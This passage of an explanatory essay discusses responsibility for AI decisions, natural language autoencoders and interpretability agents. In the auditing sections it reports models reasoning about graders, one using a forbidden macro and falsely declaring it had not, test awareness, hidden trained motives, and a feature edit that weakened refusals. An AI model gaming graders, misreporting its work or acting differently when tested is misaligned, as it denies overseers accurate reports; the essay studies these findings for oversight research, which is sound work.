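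Likewise, if the doctor learned enough from the explainer to manage without it, the understanding would be hers. They doubt that people will be able to do this with many of the concepts that AI systems produce, even if explainable AI makes great progress, because human capacities and representations are too different from those of the systems. That makes A[E] attractive, because it would let the doctor rely on the explainer permanently and still be the one who understands.

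Hernández-Orallo and Vold say it is crucial that the extender, the device that extends a person's abilities, is not autonomous. If a device carries out the task by itself, it and the human are collaborating. Telakivi and colleagues explain that an extended agent's action is not shared, because the extender is not an agent that could share it. The human is therefore the only candidate for responsibility, and would plausibly remain responsible for what she does with the device.

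They allow that a parent can extend a child's thinking, but this example fits the requirement badly because parents are autonomous. Perhaps what matters is how E behaves in the task at hand. A parent would then extend the child's thinking by reminding them of a forgotten word, but not by writing their essay.

They also see how companies might abuse the idea. Where the law forbids an autonomous system or requires human supervision, a company could use an extended human and leave her with the responsibility, as software licences usually do with users. They call such people extended "zombies". A hospital that gave a doctor an explainer mainly to get a human signature on the form would be doing something similar.

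### Whether an explainer acts on its own

In the original example, the doctor read a finished report, which is more like sending a novel off for translation than working with a translator. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe a common view that a calculator does not improve a person's mathematics, because it does the multiplication for them. The report likewise spared the doctor from investigating the model. To be extended by the explainer, she would at least have to work with it, choosing letters, asking what the model did with each and following up answers that looked odd.

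Even then, the explainer may be too independent to count as part of the user's mind. In their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Keeling, Gabriel and colleagues argue that AI assistants are agents, not merely parts of a user's extended mind. They define an agent as something that can perceive and act on its surroundings autonomously in pursuit of a goal. An assistant asked to book a restaurant might check the user's calendar, ask about her tastes, search the web and fill in the booking form. Its autonomy is bounded because the user sets the goal, but unlike a notebook, it is autonomous enough to act in ways its user and developers did not expect. Keeling and colleagues do not claim that assistants have beliefs or desires, and they chose their definition because it is useful for ethics, so it does not show that every AI tool is an agent.

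In *Extended human agency*, Noller (2024) sees AI as an extension of human action, not as a tool or a separate subject, because its training data, algorithms and purposes all come from people. He holds that people remain ultimately responsible for the purposes AI serves, and distinguishes this view from accounts on which humans and machines share responsibility.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of autonomy. Keeling and colleagues mean the ability to plan and carry out steps towards a goal, while Noller means the ability to set one's own goals. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) uses a stricter sense still, in which language models lack autonomy because they depend on people to keep them running and have no standards of their own. It also argues that they are not "just another tool", since using them may increase or reduce the user's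 own autonomy. Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe non-autonomous systems as ones that "do not perform tasks on their own", which is closest to Keeling and colleagues' sense.

By that standard, some explainers could be extenders. An explainer that puts into words a part of the model's internal state chosen by the doctor does nothing until she asks. One that decides for itself which tests to run, which ideas to drop and what to leave out of the report is an agent, even if she set the goal. With an explainer like that, she is like someone who has commissioned an investigation. Noller would still say that people are responsible for it, because he traces AI back to the purposes of individuals and whole societies. But this does not help to find the particular person the tracing condition requires, since it was not a society that approved the hospital's model.

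Outsiders may blame the doctor anyway. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI together produce a morally ambiguous outcome, people shift responsibility onto the human because they see the AI as less autonomous. This is apparently because they expect an AI to have a limited role in a team, not because they think it lacks the mental ability to decide. If so, the doctor could get most of the blame even when the explainer had done most of the investigating. The fact that people assign blame this way does not make it fair.

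### Half of the tracing condition each

Suppose the explainer has the technical grasp of the model that part (a) of the tracing condition requires, and the doctor meets part (b) because she knows that others may hold her responsible for the model's use. Taken literally, the condition is still not met, because it requires at least one human who meets both parts. The explainer is not human, and the doctor meets only part (b). Together, as the collective A+E, they fall short in the same way as the programmers and commanders, who each met only one part.

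A defender could reply that if the doctor and explainer form A[E], one human does meet both parts of the condition: the doctor as extended. This is the best argument for letting the pair satisfy the condition, and intuitive judgements about coupling will not refute it. But it is difficult to combine with the assumption that the explainer holds part (a) by itself. An explainer that could work out unaided what the model can do and what its use may bring about would be performing the task on its own, and so would be too autonomous to be an extender. If it could not, the doctor would have to supply some of the understanding, and the two parts would no longer be neatly divided between them.

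Riku counts as extended even though he cannot read emotions and the helmet does it for him, but the helmet only reports an emotion, and Riku works out what it means for how he should act. An explainer could do the same for the doctor by reporting, for example, that the model gives great weight to the length of a letter. She would then have to see that a colleague who writes two urgent lines about chest pain is putting a patient in danger. If she can regularly work out such consequences, including for letters the explainer has not mentioned, she has a good part of (a) herself. Otherwise, a device that holds the rest will not make up for what she lacks, however closely she works with it.

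### Blaming a pair

Neil Levy (2018), in *Socializing Responsibility*, would allow a person and a wearable AI device to be a responsible agent together, even if neither was one alone. Philosophers usually pick out a person and ask whether she responds to reasons. Levy proposes looking for responsiveness to reasons first and treating whatever has it as the agent, which may be several people, or people together with institutions or objects.

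Levy's main example comes from Derk Pereboom, who imagined neuroscientists manipulating a man named Plum into murdering Ms. White. Philosophers usually ask whether Plum is responsible, but Levy also asks about the system made up of Plum and the neuroscientists. Each of them might respond to so little of the information that none understands what they are doing, while their combined responses are sensitive to reasons. Levy compares this with a well-known reply to John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following an instruction book. According to the reply, the person does not understand Chinese but the whole system does. Similarly, one might say that the doctor and her explainer together understand the model although she does not.

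Levy then has to explain how anyone could hold such an agent to account. He points to nations and corporations, which people fine, shun or ask for an apology, sometimes without blaming every member. It may also be possible to dissolve a composite agent without harming the people in it, as the hospital could do by taking the explainer away from the doctor. But a corporation has officers, funds and records that outlast its staff, while the pair has no money except the doctor's, and only she can apologise or feel guilt. Any other form of blame would therefore fall on her or on no one. Levy admits that some composite agents may break up before anyone thinks of holding them to account, and a pair that existed for one afternoon's approval could easily be one of them.

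*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) mentions human-AI teams as responsible actors we might come to recognise. For now, it treats the moral agency of institutions as reducible to that of their human members, and holds that AI systems are not moral agents. If we treated the pair the same way, the pair's responsibility would reduce to the doctor's, and she would have to meet the conditions herself.

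Levy doubts that many real groups are integrated enough to be responsible agents. He is also sceptical about moral responsibility in general, so he offers his conditions to people who are not sceptical. He insists that members do not become responsible just because their group is not. If the doctor lacked the information she needed and was not to blame for lacking it, she is blameless, even if this leaves nobody to blame.

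It is harder to say whether the doctor was to blame for lacking it, but Levy's view would favour her. Until the mid-1980s, physicians did not give antibiotics for peptic ulcers, and Levy thinks they were not at fault, because they acted on what they had good reason to regard as medical knowledge. Individual physicians see too few patients, who differ in too many ways, to test such claims themselves. He thinks people are to blame for their ignorance only if they passed up what they recognised as a real opportunity to test their belief. If it never occurred to the doctor to try a one-line letter, she would be blameless by this standard. The tracing condition is stricter, because it covers people who were in a position to understand and did not. Other philosophers also reject Levy's view and argue that people are often to blame for ignorance they never thought to question.

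The comparison with ulcers is also weaker than it looks. No family doctor could have run a controlled trial of antibiotics, but the doctor in the hospital could easily have tried a few letters of her own on the model. The hospital could tell every approver to do this before signing. She would then know she could check the explainer, and if she didn't, she would be at fault even on Levy's view.

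## Natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's internal states in English

The doctor can find out what the hospital's model does by trying letters of her own, but she still has to guess why. If it is a language model, she could also use an explainer that reads its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while it processes a letter. Activations hold much of the information the model has computed so far, but people cannot read them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced an explainer that turns an activation into a few lines of English. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, created this explainer and uses it when reviewing new models before release.

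The idea goes back to 2023, when OpenAI researchers had a language model label individual neurons in an older model, GPT-2, based on the texts that activated each neuron most. They scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recalls the researchers' warning that the score could not show whether a label described what a neuron does or only something that correlates with it.

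### How the method works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after compressing it into a restricted code. In a natural language autoencoder, the input is an activation and the code is English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues leave the target model unchanged and train two copies of it.

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description of it. It writes four or five short passages.
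2. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer that the activation came from, receives only the description. It produces a list of numbers as long as the original.
3. Training adjusts both copies so that the new list comes closer to the original.

Write h for the original activation and ĥ for the reconstruction. Training reduces this loss:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

To get ‖h − ĥ‖², subtract one list from the other number by number, square the differences and add them up. The average covers many activations and the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each. Because the loss means little by itself, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares it with the error of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

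FVE = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it is perfect. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two. A letter about chest pain produces (0.6, 0.8) and a letter about a routine check produces (0.8, 0.6), so the average is (0.7, 0.7). The reconstructor returns (0.65, 0.75) for the first letter and (0.75, 0.65) for the second. Every number is off by 0.05, so the squared error for each letter is 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.005. Guessing the average would give 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 for each letter. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.005 ÷ 0.02 = 0.75, within the range of 0.6 to 0.8 that the autoencoders for the Claude models reached.

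The reconstructor learns by correcting its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with training favouring the descriptions that help the reconstructor get closest to the original activation. This training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs the text turned to gibberish while the score went up, because the two copies could still pass information to each other.

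Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore prepare both copies before the main training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would have to be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. The verbalizer first learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse, which already gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from this style. The descriptions are fluent because the verbalizer learned from another model's fluent guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that those guesses introduce biases they have not measured.

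### What auditors have found with it

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that researchers used the method during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader. Neither the prompts nor the model's output mentioned grading. An overseer would want to know this, because a model that adapts its answers to a grader may behave differently when there isn't one. But the evidence is a verbalizer's description, so its value depends on how far such descriptions can be trusted.

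Other evidence supported some of the earlier findings. Claude Mythos Preview, told to complete a task without macros, used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, and the false line was visible in the script. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another foreign language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

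Auditors also use the method to check whether a model recognises a safety test as a test, since its good behaviour might then not carry over to real use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden motive when the researchers already knew the answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes and concealed why. According to Anthropic, auditors with the method found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while auditors without it succeeded less than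 3% of the time, even with other tools for inspecting a model's internal states. The method helped, but auditors using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts. The auditors were also AI agents that ran their own experiments, so the test did not measure what a person would have understood.

Bazzani and Mossing tried the method on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with tasks meant to resemble auditing. In one, they asked it to guess a blogger's age, the period of a book or the first language of someone writing in English. They worded each question 32 ways and gave the model either the text or descriptions of its own activations from reading the text. With almost every wording, the model did better from the descriptions, which suggests that the descriptions brought out information it had registered but could not otherwise report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so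 an auditor who can give the text to a stronger model may need the descriptions less.

In another task, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact with a broken tool, and Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases where it made up an answer without admitting it. Descriptions of activations from the made-up passage sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The false alarm rate on honest transcripts was about 1%. But results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this task to compare versions of the method.

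An improved version of the method draws on activations from many layers and from earlier points in the text, and it does better on most of the tests. Performance on mathematics problems and on working out the dates of books fell after the early stages of training, even though the reconstructions kept improving, so a developer who watched only the reconstruction score would not have noticed.

### Identifying an activation and explaining it

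Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. A faithful explanation must also be right about what the activation does. They compare reconstruction with a direct test of an activation's role. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and traced a feature for Texas that became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap should not have had this effect if the Texas feature had played no part in the answer.

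Reconstruction does not test anything of this kind. Take the chest-pain letter again, whose activation was (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that it is two lines long. Here are two descriptions of the activation:

- A short referral letter about chest pain, which the model is ranking low because the letter is short.
- A short referral letter about chest pain, which the model is ranking low because the pain sounds mild.

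Only the first description is true. Suppose the reconstructor turns it into (0.65, 0.75) and the false one into (0.55, 0.85). Each number is again off by 0.05, so both have a squared error of 0.005. Both are much closer to this letter's activation than to the (0.8, 0.6) of the routine check, so either would pick out the right letter. The phrase "short referral letter about chest pain" brings both reconstructions most of the way to the activation. The rest of each description affects the score by moving the numbers, whether or not it is true. A doctor who read the false description would look for a fault in how the model judges pain and might never consider the letter's length.

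The numbers in this example are invented, but Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar in a published autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï treated the verbalizer's description of an activation as true and had another model alter one claim in it. The reconstructor then turned each version back into an activation, and the version that came closer to the real activation won. Against descriptions of other conversations, the original won all 320 comparisons. In a harder test, the reconstructor was used to match a description to one of 40 activations, and the match was correct 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. But against versions with one false claim, the original won only 60.2% of comparisons. That result comes from 35 conversations and has a margin of error from 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the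 50% expected from chance.

In one case, the false version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". A false claim of this sort made the reconstruction worse by an average of 0.06 degrees, measured as an angle between lists of numbers. A light rewording that kept every claim true made it worse by an average of 1.78 degrees, so the reconstruction test was more sensitive to wording than to truth.

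Denamganaï's judge had an advantage over a human overseer because it compared each description with the real activation, which she could not interpret. But she could read the conversation and notice that it was about trademarks, and Denamganaï did not test how well comparing descriptions with the conversation works. The altered claims all concerned the content of the conversation, so the test leaves out claims about what the model was doing with that content. Those claims matter most to an overseer, and she cannot check them by reading the conversation.

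Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence that descriptions do more than identify an internal state. Deleting true claims from descriptions worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to use for judging single claims. Šekrst and Geld reply that true claims about a text are simply closer to it on average. They add that if the reconstruction score rewarded truth, false claims should have become rarer during training, but their rate stayed about the same.

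Experiments that changed the model's behaviour provide stronger evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tends to complete a couplet about a carrot with a line ending in "rabbit", and descriptions of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout a description, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. In another experiment, the model had to give an odd number, although its instructions indicated a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, even though the edit mentioned no number.

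Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the answer but doubt that the experiment shows it to be a belief, because adding the difference may simply have had the same effect as telling the model that even numbers bring a penalty. This dispute matters less to the doctor than to a philosopher, because an overseer who changes a description and sees the model's behaviour change as predicted has learned something about what the model will do, whether or not the activation is a belief.

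### Invented details and repeated input

Verbalizers' descriptions often contain false claims. One description of the rabbit couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Another, of a text about Korean historical records, named a particular Korean chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust broad themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur in descriptions of neighbouring words. In their tests, broad themes and recurring claims were more often true.

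Even true details in a description may depend little on the activation. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took descriptions written by a published Qwen-2.5-7B verbalizer and changed specific claims one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, even though the reconstructions were good overall. Rewording the descriptions did little harm, but masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the general subject seems to matter far more than any particular fact. Dingeto treats 2% as a lower bound because the test often misses what it looks for. In one check, it detected a topic known to be present in the activation only 28% of the time.

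Another worry is that the verbalizer mostly summarises the input text instead of describing the model's internal states. It was first trained on summaries, and it sometimes copies sentences from the text. Bazzani and Mossing built a version that reads twelve neighbouring activations at once, and its descriptions repeated on average 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens of the text, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64. The twelve-activation version reached about 0.8, so repeating the input can account for much of the score.

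But Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* that summarising the text cannot explain. They used copies of four models, with each copy trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They gave all the copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words, and applied verbalizers that had been trained only on the original models. The description named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the points in the prompts, and another copy's word at 2.8% of points at most. Since the text was the same for every copy, the differences must have come from the activations.

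This shows that a verbalizer can reveal something in the model that is not in the text, but naming a secret word is easier than explaining a decision. The results also depend on which points in a text are described. Each description takes up to 500 tokens to generate in the Claude version, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe every point in a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes said outright that it might be in a test, yet descriptions of the points right next to that statement did not mention the suspicion. An overseer should therefore not take the absence of a worrying description as a sign that nothing is wrong.

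### Training for true descriptions

If the reconstruction score does not reward truth, developers could reward it directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward in which a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, raised a description's score for accurate claims and lowered it for false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mostly because the descriptions grew vague. For example, given a notice about a Korean language award with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary autoencoder invented an event at Loyola University in Chicago, while the one trained for accuracy described an academic event in a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a short final stage of training improved accuracy substantially and increased vagueness only slightly.

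However, the judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations. It was instructed neither to reward nor to penalize claims about the model's inner state, which was reasonable because it had nothing to check them against. The training therefore improves the statements that an overseer could have checked herself, but it gives her no direct reason to trust the sentence about why the model ranked a letter low.

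Dingeto tried rewarding verbalizers for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward went up because the verbalizer learned to merge and rearrange its sentences, but a separate check of individual claims found no improvement. Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on made-up stories with known facts. In all five ordinary runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote something false and the reconstructor learned to read it as a signal for something else. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had been trained separately, most of the false wording no longer helped reconstruction.

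Dingeto's own solution, RECAP, changes the target model instead. During its training, developers add simple components that must predict chosen facts from the activation, which encourages the model to keep those facts in an easily readable form. In the made-up stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. In a small real model, Pythia-160M, they did so only 44% to 46% of the time, but a simple independent detector could usually tell their true claims from their false ones. The hospital could not apply RECAP to a model it had bought. Someone would also have to decide in advance which facts to keep readable, and would probably not have thought of letter length.

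### Microscope, translator or witness

The true description would let the doctor explain the ranking in her own words and predict that other short letters will rank low too. The false one would leave her just as sure, and she could not tell from either text whether length or pain had decided the ranking.

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions help with this kind of question. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a mark beside one option, which was the right answer in the first thirty questions and a wrong one in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, then had a judge try to tell from a description whether the mark had caused the error. Scores on this task rose early in training, but neither further training nor any of the improvements that helped elsewhere raised them again. They also cite Adam Karvonen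 and colleagues, who found that descriptions of activations were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If understanding includes being able to say what would happen in new cases, this is the most discouraging result for the method. One possible reason is that a single activation contains little about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

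Anthropic introduced the method as one that "does speak for itself", unlike earlier tools whose output needs trained interpreters. But the descriptions come from a verbalizer, a language model that has learned what descriptions usually look like, so they may reflect that learning as well as the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbalizer could infer things that the activation does not contain. It may also describe the same activation differently the next time. Some of the older tools that need trained interpreters are closer to direct measurement, because they apply a simple fixed calculation to the activation.

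The comparison with a translator fits the training better, because reconstruction resembles checking a translation by translating it back. This check is known to miss mistakes that both translators share. The German word *Gift* means poison. If one translator renders it as "present" and a second turns "present" back into *Gift*, the German text comes back intact, but the English reader has been misled. Dingeto's private codes pose the same problem. Anyone who knows both languages could catch the translators' mistake, but no one can read activations well enough to catch a verbalizer's mistakes this way.

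Šekrst and Geld compare the verbalizer to a witness whose description of a suspect is good enough for the police to find him in a line-up but does not establish what he did. People can be wrong even about their own reasons. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive and then secretly handed them the other one. Many did not notice the swap and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

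The comparison to a witness is the most useful one for an overseer, since it suggests she should look for other evidence to check a description. It still makes the verbalizer look a little better than it is, because human witnesses have reputations and can answer questions, while a verbalizer receives only one activation. Some related systems do take questions, but when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some, rewording a question could shift their scores by 10%, and they sometimes confidently made up answers.

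The researchers who investigated the Russian answers used the descriptions as leads. The descriptions pointed to the user's supposed native language, so the researchers changed a prompt and searched the training data. They could then explain the Russian answers without relying on the descriptions, so the understanding was their own. The doctor cannot search the training data, but a description can suggest what to vary in letters she writes herself. If a longer version of the chest-pain letter, with the same symptoms, moves up the list, that is evidence against the description that gave mild pain as the reason for its place.

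She has no such test for a hidden motive. Šekrst and Geld point out that confirming descriptions by other means works best for ordinary behaviour and worst for deception, hidden goals and awareness of being tested, which are what auditors most want the method for. Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly. They made test prompts more realistic, and signs of awareness in the descriptions tended to become rarer, as they had predicted. Šekrst and Geld reply that some other difference between tests and real use, such as the artificial style of the prompts, could have produced the same pattern.

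An overseer who approves a model on evidence like this is relying on descriptions that nobody has been able to confirm. She may still be right to do so if she knows how often such descriptions are wrong. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the descriptions' rate of false claims about the text, which people can check, and treating it as the minimum error rate to expect in claims about the model's reasons. They also want descriptions to separate identifying an activation from saying what it does, and to mark the latter as a hypothesis until someone has tested it. A hospital could ask its supplier for both, so that the doctor would know the sentence about mild pain was an untested hypothesis.

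## AI agents that carry out interpretability research

A verbalizer's description can suggest what to test, but the doctor still has to think of the experiments and run them. An interpretability agent, which is a language model that can run software, does this work itself. It forms hypotheses about what happens inside a target model, tests them and writes up a conclusion. Someone who reads only the conclusion does not see the evidence for it, but the agent also leaves a record of its experiments, which a verbalizer's description does not provide.

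### How InterpAgent works

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system called InterpAgent, which mainly studies features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a model's activations. The autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and researchers hope that each feature stands for something people recognise, such as French text. The autoencoder doesn't identify what each feature stands for, so researchers usually have a language model label it, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-2's neurons, and do no further analysis.

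InterpAgent consists of a supervisor and two sub-agents, FeatureFinder and FeatureExplainer. Suppose a user asks for features related to Spanish.

1. FeatureFinder runs Spanish prompts and other prompts through the target model and records how strongly each feature responds. It keeps the features that respond much more to Spanish.
2. FeatureExplainer takes one of these features and collects several hypotheses about what activates it.
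3. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then runs them all through the target model.
4. It scores each hypothesis on seven measures. Some compare the feature's activity on the two sets of prompts. Others rely on a language model, which might have to pick out the activating texts with only the hypothesis to go on.
5. It ranks the hypotheses, looks at where they did badly and writes new versions. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the best hypothesis stays the same and new control prompts produce no further counterexamples.

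If two quite different hypotheses do about equally well, the agent reports both. In one case, the usual method had labelled a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that informal French was the main trigger.

The system logs every prompt, score and intervention, so anyone who doubts the French label can look up the prompts behind it and run them again. These logs make the agent's work much easier to check than a verbalizer's description, but a reader cannot tell from them which tests the agent failed to think of. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando acknowledge that the results depend on how well the underlying language model writes informative test cases, which it does less well for abstract features.

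In the same paper, a revised hypothesis beat the original label for about 80% of features when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 4 Sonnet. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because four revised hypotheses competed against one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would come first 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won about 37% of the time, more than the 20% expected by chance. The French example is more convincing than these percentages because it shows what the first label got wrong.

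In a safety test, the agent looked for a feature connected with explosives. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando then pushed a small model's activations away from that feature, and the model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request. It still answered harmless questions and refused an unrelated illicit request. This is evidence that the feature affects the model's behaviour, although Marin-Llobet and Ferrando illustrate the effect with only a few prompts.

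### Agreement with human experts

Comparing an agent's conclusions with those of human researchers seems a natural way to test it. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They collected six published analyses of circuits, which are groups of model components that together perform a particular task. One circuit lets the small model GPT-2 complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Many of its components are attention heads, which move information between words. Some heads copy the right name, and others help rule out the repeated one.

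The agent received a list of each circuit's components and had to find out what each one did. It proposed three to five hypotheses at a time, chose experiments and revised its ideas. In one kind of experiment, it replaced a component's output with its output on a different prompt and observed how the model's answer changed. It made about 14 tool calls per component and then grouped components that seemed to do the same job. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether the explanations matched those of the human experts.

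The agent did fairly well, though it rarely matched the experts completely. But a simpler system, which gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one go, did about as well. Haklay and colleagues also found several reasons to distrust the apparent match.

Human explanations can be wrong. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 texts, it attended most to that token in only 42% of them. An agent that noticed this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the human explanation. Comparing a system's conclusions with human explanations also ignores how the system reached them. The agent had tested whether its ideas about people's names also held for companies, which the simpler system could not do, but it earned no credit for this.

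The most serious problem is that Claude could give some of the answers from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the components and their functions. During the experiments, it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations used different terms from the original paper. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorised the circuit.

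To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. An agent working only from memory would not have been affected, so this one must have used the results. But it is unclear whether it withstood moderate noise by remembering the answer or by spotting patterns that were still visible. A good score on a well-known circuit is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent would analyse a hospital's model that nobody has studied.

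Haklay and colleagues propose a check that does not use human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly change the model's output. They separately swap the part of each head that determines where it attends and the part that determines what it passes on. The distance between heads A and B is then:

d(A, B) = ½ (√JSD₁ + √JSD₂)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much a swap changes the model's predictions for the next token, with 0 meaning no change. JSD₁ is for the first swap and JSD₂ for the second. A group of heads scores well if its members are closer to each other than to heads in other groups. On a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groupings between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's average scores ranged from −0.13 to 0.07, and were better than random but worse than the experts' on all five tasks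 with reported scores.

This check tests only how the agent groups the heads. The agent could group three heads correctly and still misdescribe what they do, and an overseer would be reading that description. Haklay and colleagues offer the check as a first step.

### Whether reading activations helps an agent

An overseer wants to know why the target model behaves as it does so that she can predict what it will do next. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this and whether tools that read activations help.

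They began by collecting odd behaviour from real conversations. Google's Gemma 3 model, for example, had to explain code that contained a function for picking a random number. In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that the function would return a number from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. An agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled the model. When the agent changed them to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

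Another agent, usually based on Claude Opus 4.8, then saw only the original conversation and a proposed change, and had to estimate whether the change would affect the behaviour. Some of these agents could also consult one of three tools: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model that answers questions about activations.

Agents that used any of the tools did no better than agents that saw only the conversation. The result was the same for two target models and for predictors from three companies, and it held even after another model had spent a night trying to improve the agents' instructions. The tools improved some predictions, but cases where they missed the relevant information or were misleading cancelled out these gains. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the thing that changed and the behaviour, but they included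 a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the changes that did make a difference.

Earlier tests found that such tools help agents a good deal. In those tests, researchers trained a model to have a secret, such as a hidden word, and the secret showed up in its activations but nowhere in the text. The cause of an ordinary mistake, such as letter length for the hospital's model, is usually already in the text, so a tool adds little by naming it.

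Karvonen and colleagues also reconsidered the idea that activation-reading tools are good for suggesting hypotheses. They looked at four published cases, including the one where Claude answered English messages in Russian, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause of each from a description of the behaviour alone. The tools may therefore have been less important in these investigations than they seemed, although a good guess is easier to recognise once the answer is known.

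Karvonen and colleagues point out that nobody would need these predictions in practice, because anyone who can run the model can make the change and see what happens. The tools matter most for questions that an overseer can't check this way, such as whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested. The tools' failure on easier questions is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that they would fail on these harder ones.

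### Learning from what an agent reports

Suppose an agent correctly reports that the hospital's model ranks short letters low, and that adding irrelevant sentences to a letter moves it up the list. If the doctor has good reason to believe this, she now knows it, but she may not understand it.

Hills, who treats understanding as an ability, would say that being told something is not enough to understand it. Kenneth Boyd replied in 2017 that some things are easy enough that a listener can come to understand them through testimony. Federica Malfatti argued in 2019 that even a speaker who does not understand a subject can help a listener understand it, if a theory or other representation conveys the explanation. For example, a substitute teacher might take a class through a textbook proof that she cannot follow herself, and some pupils might understand it.

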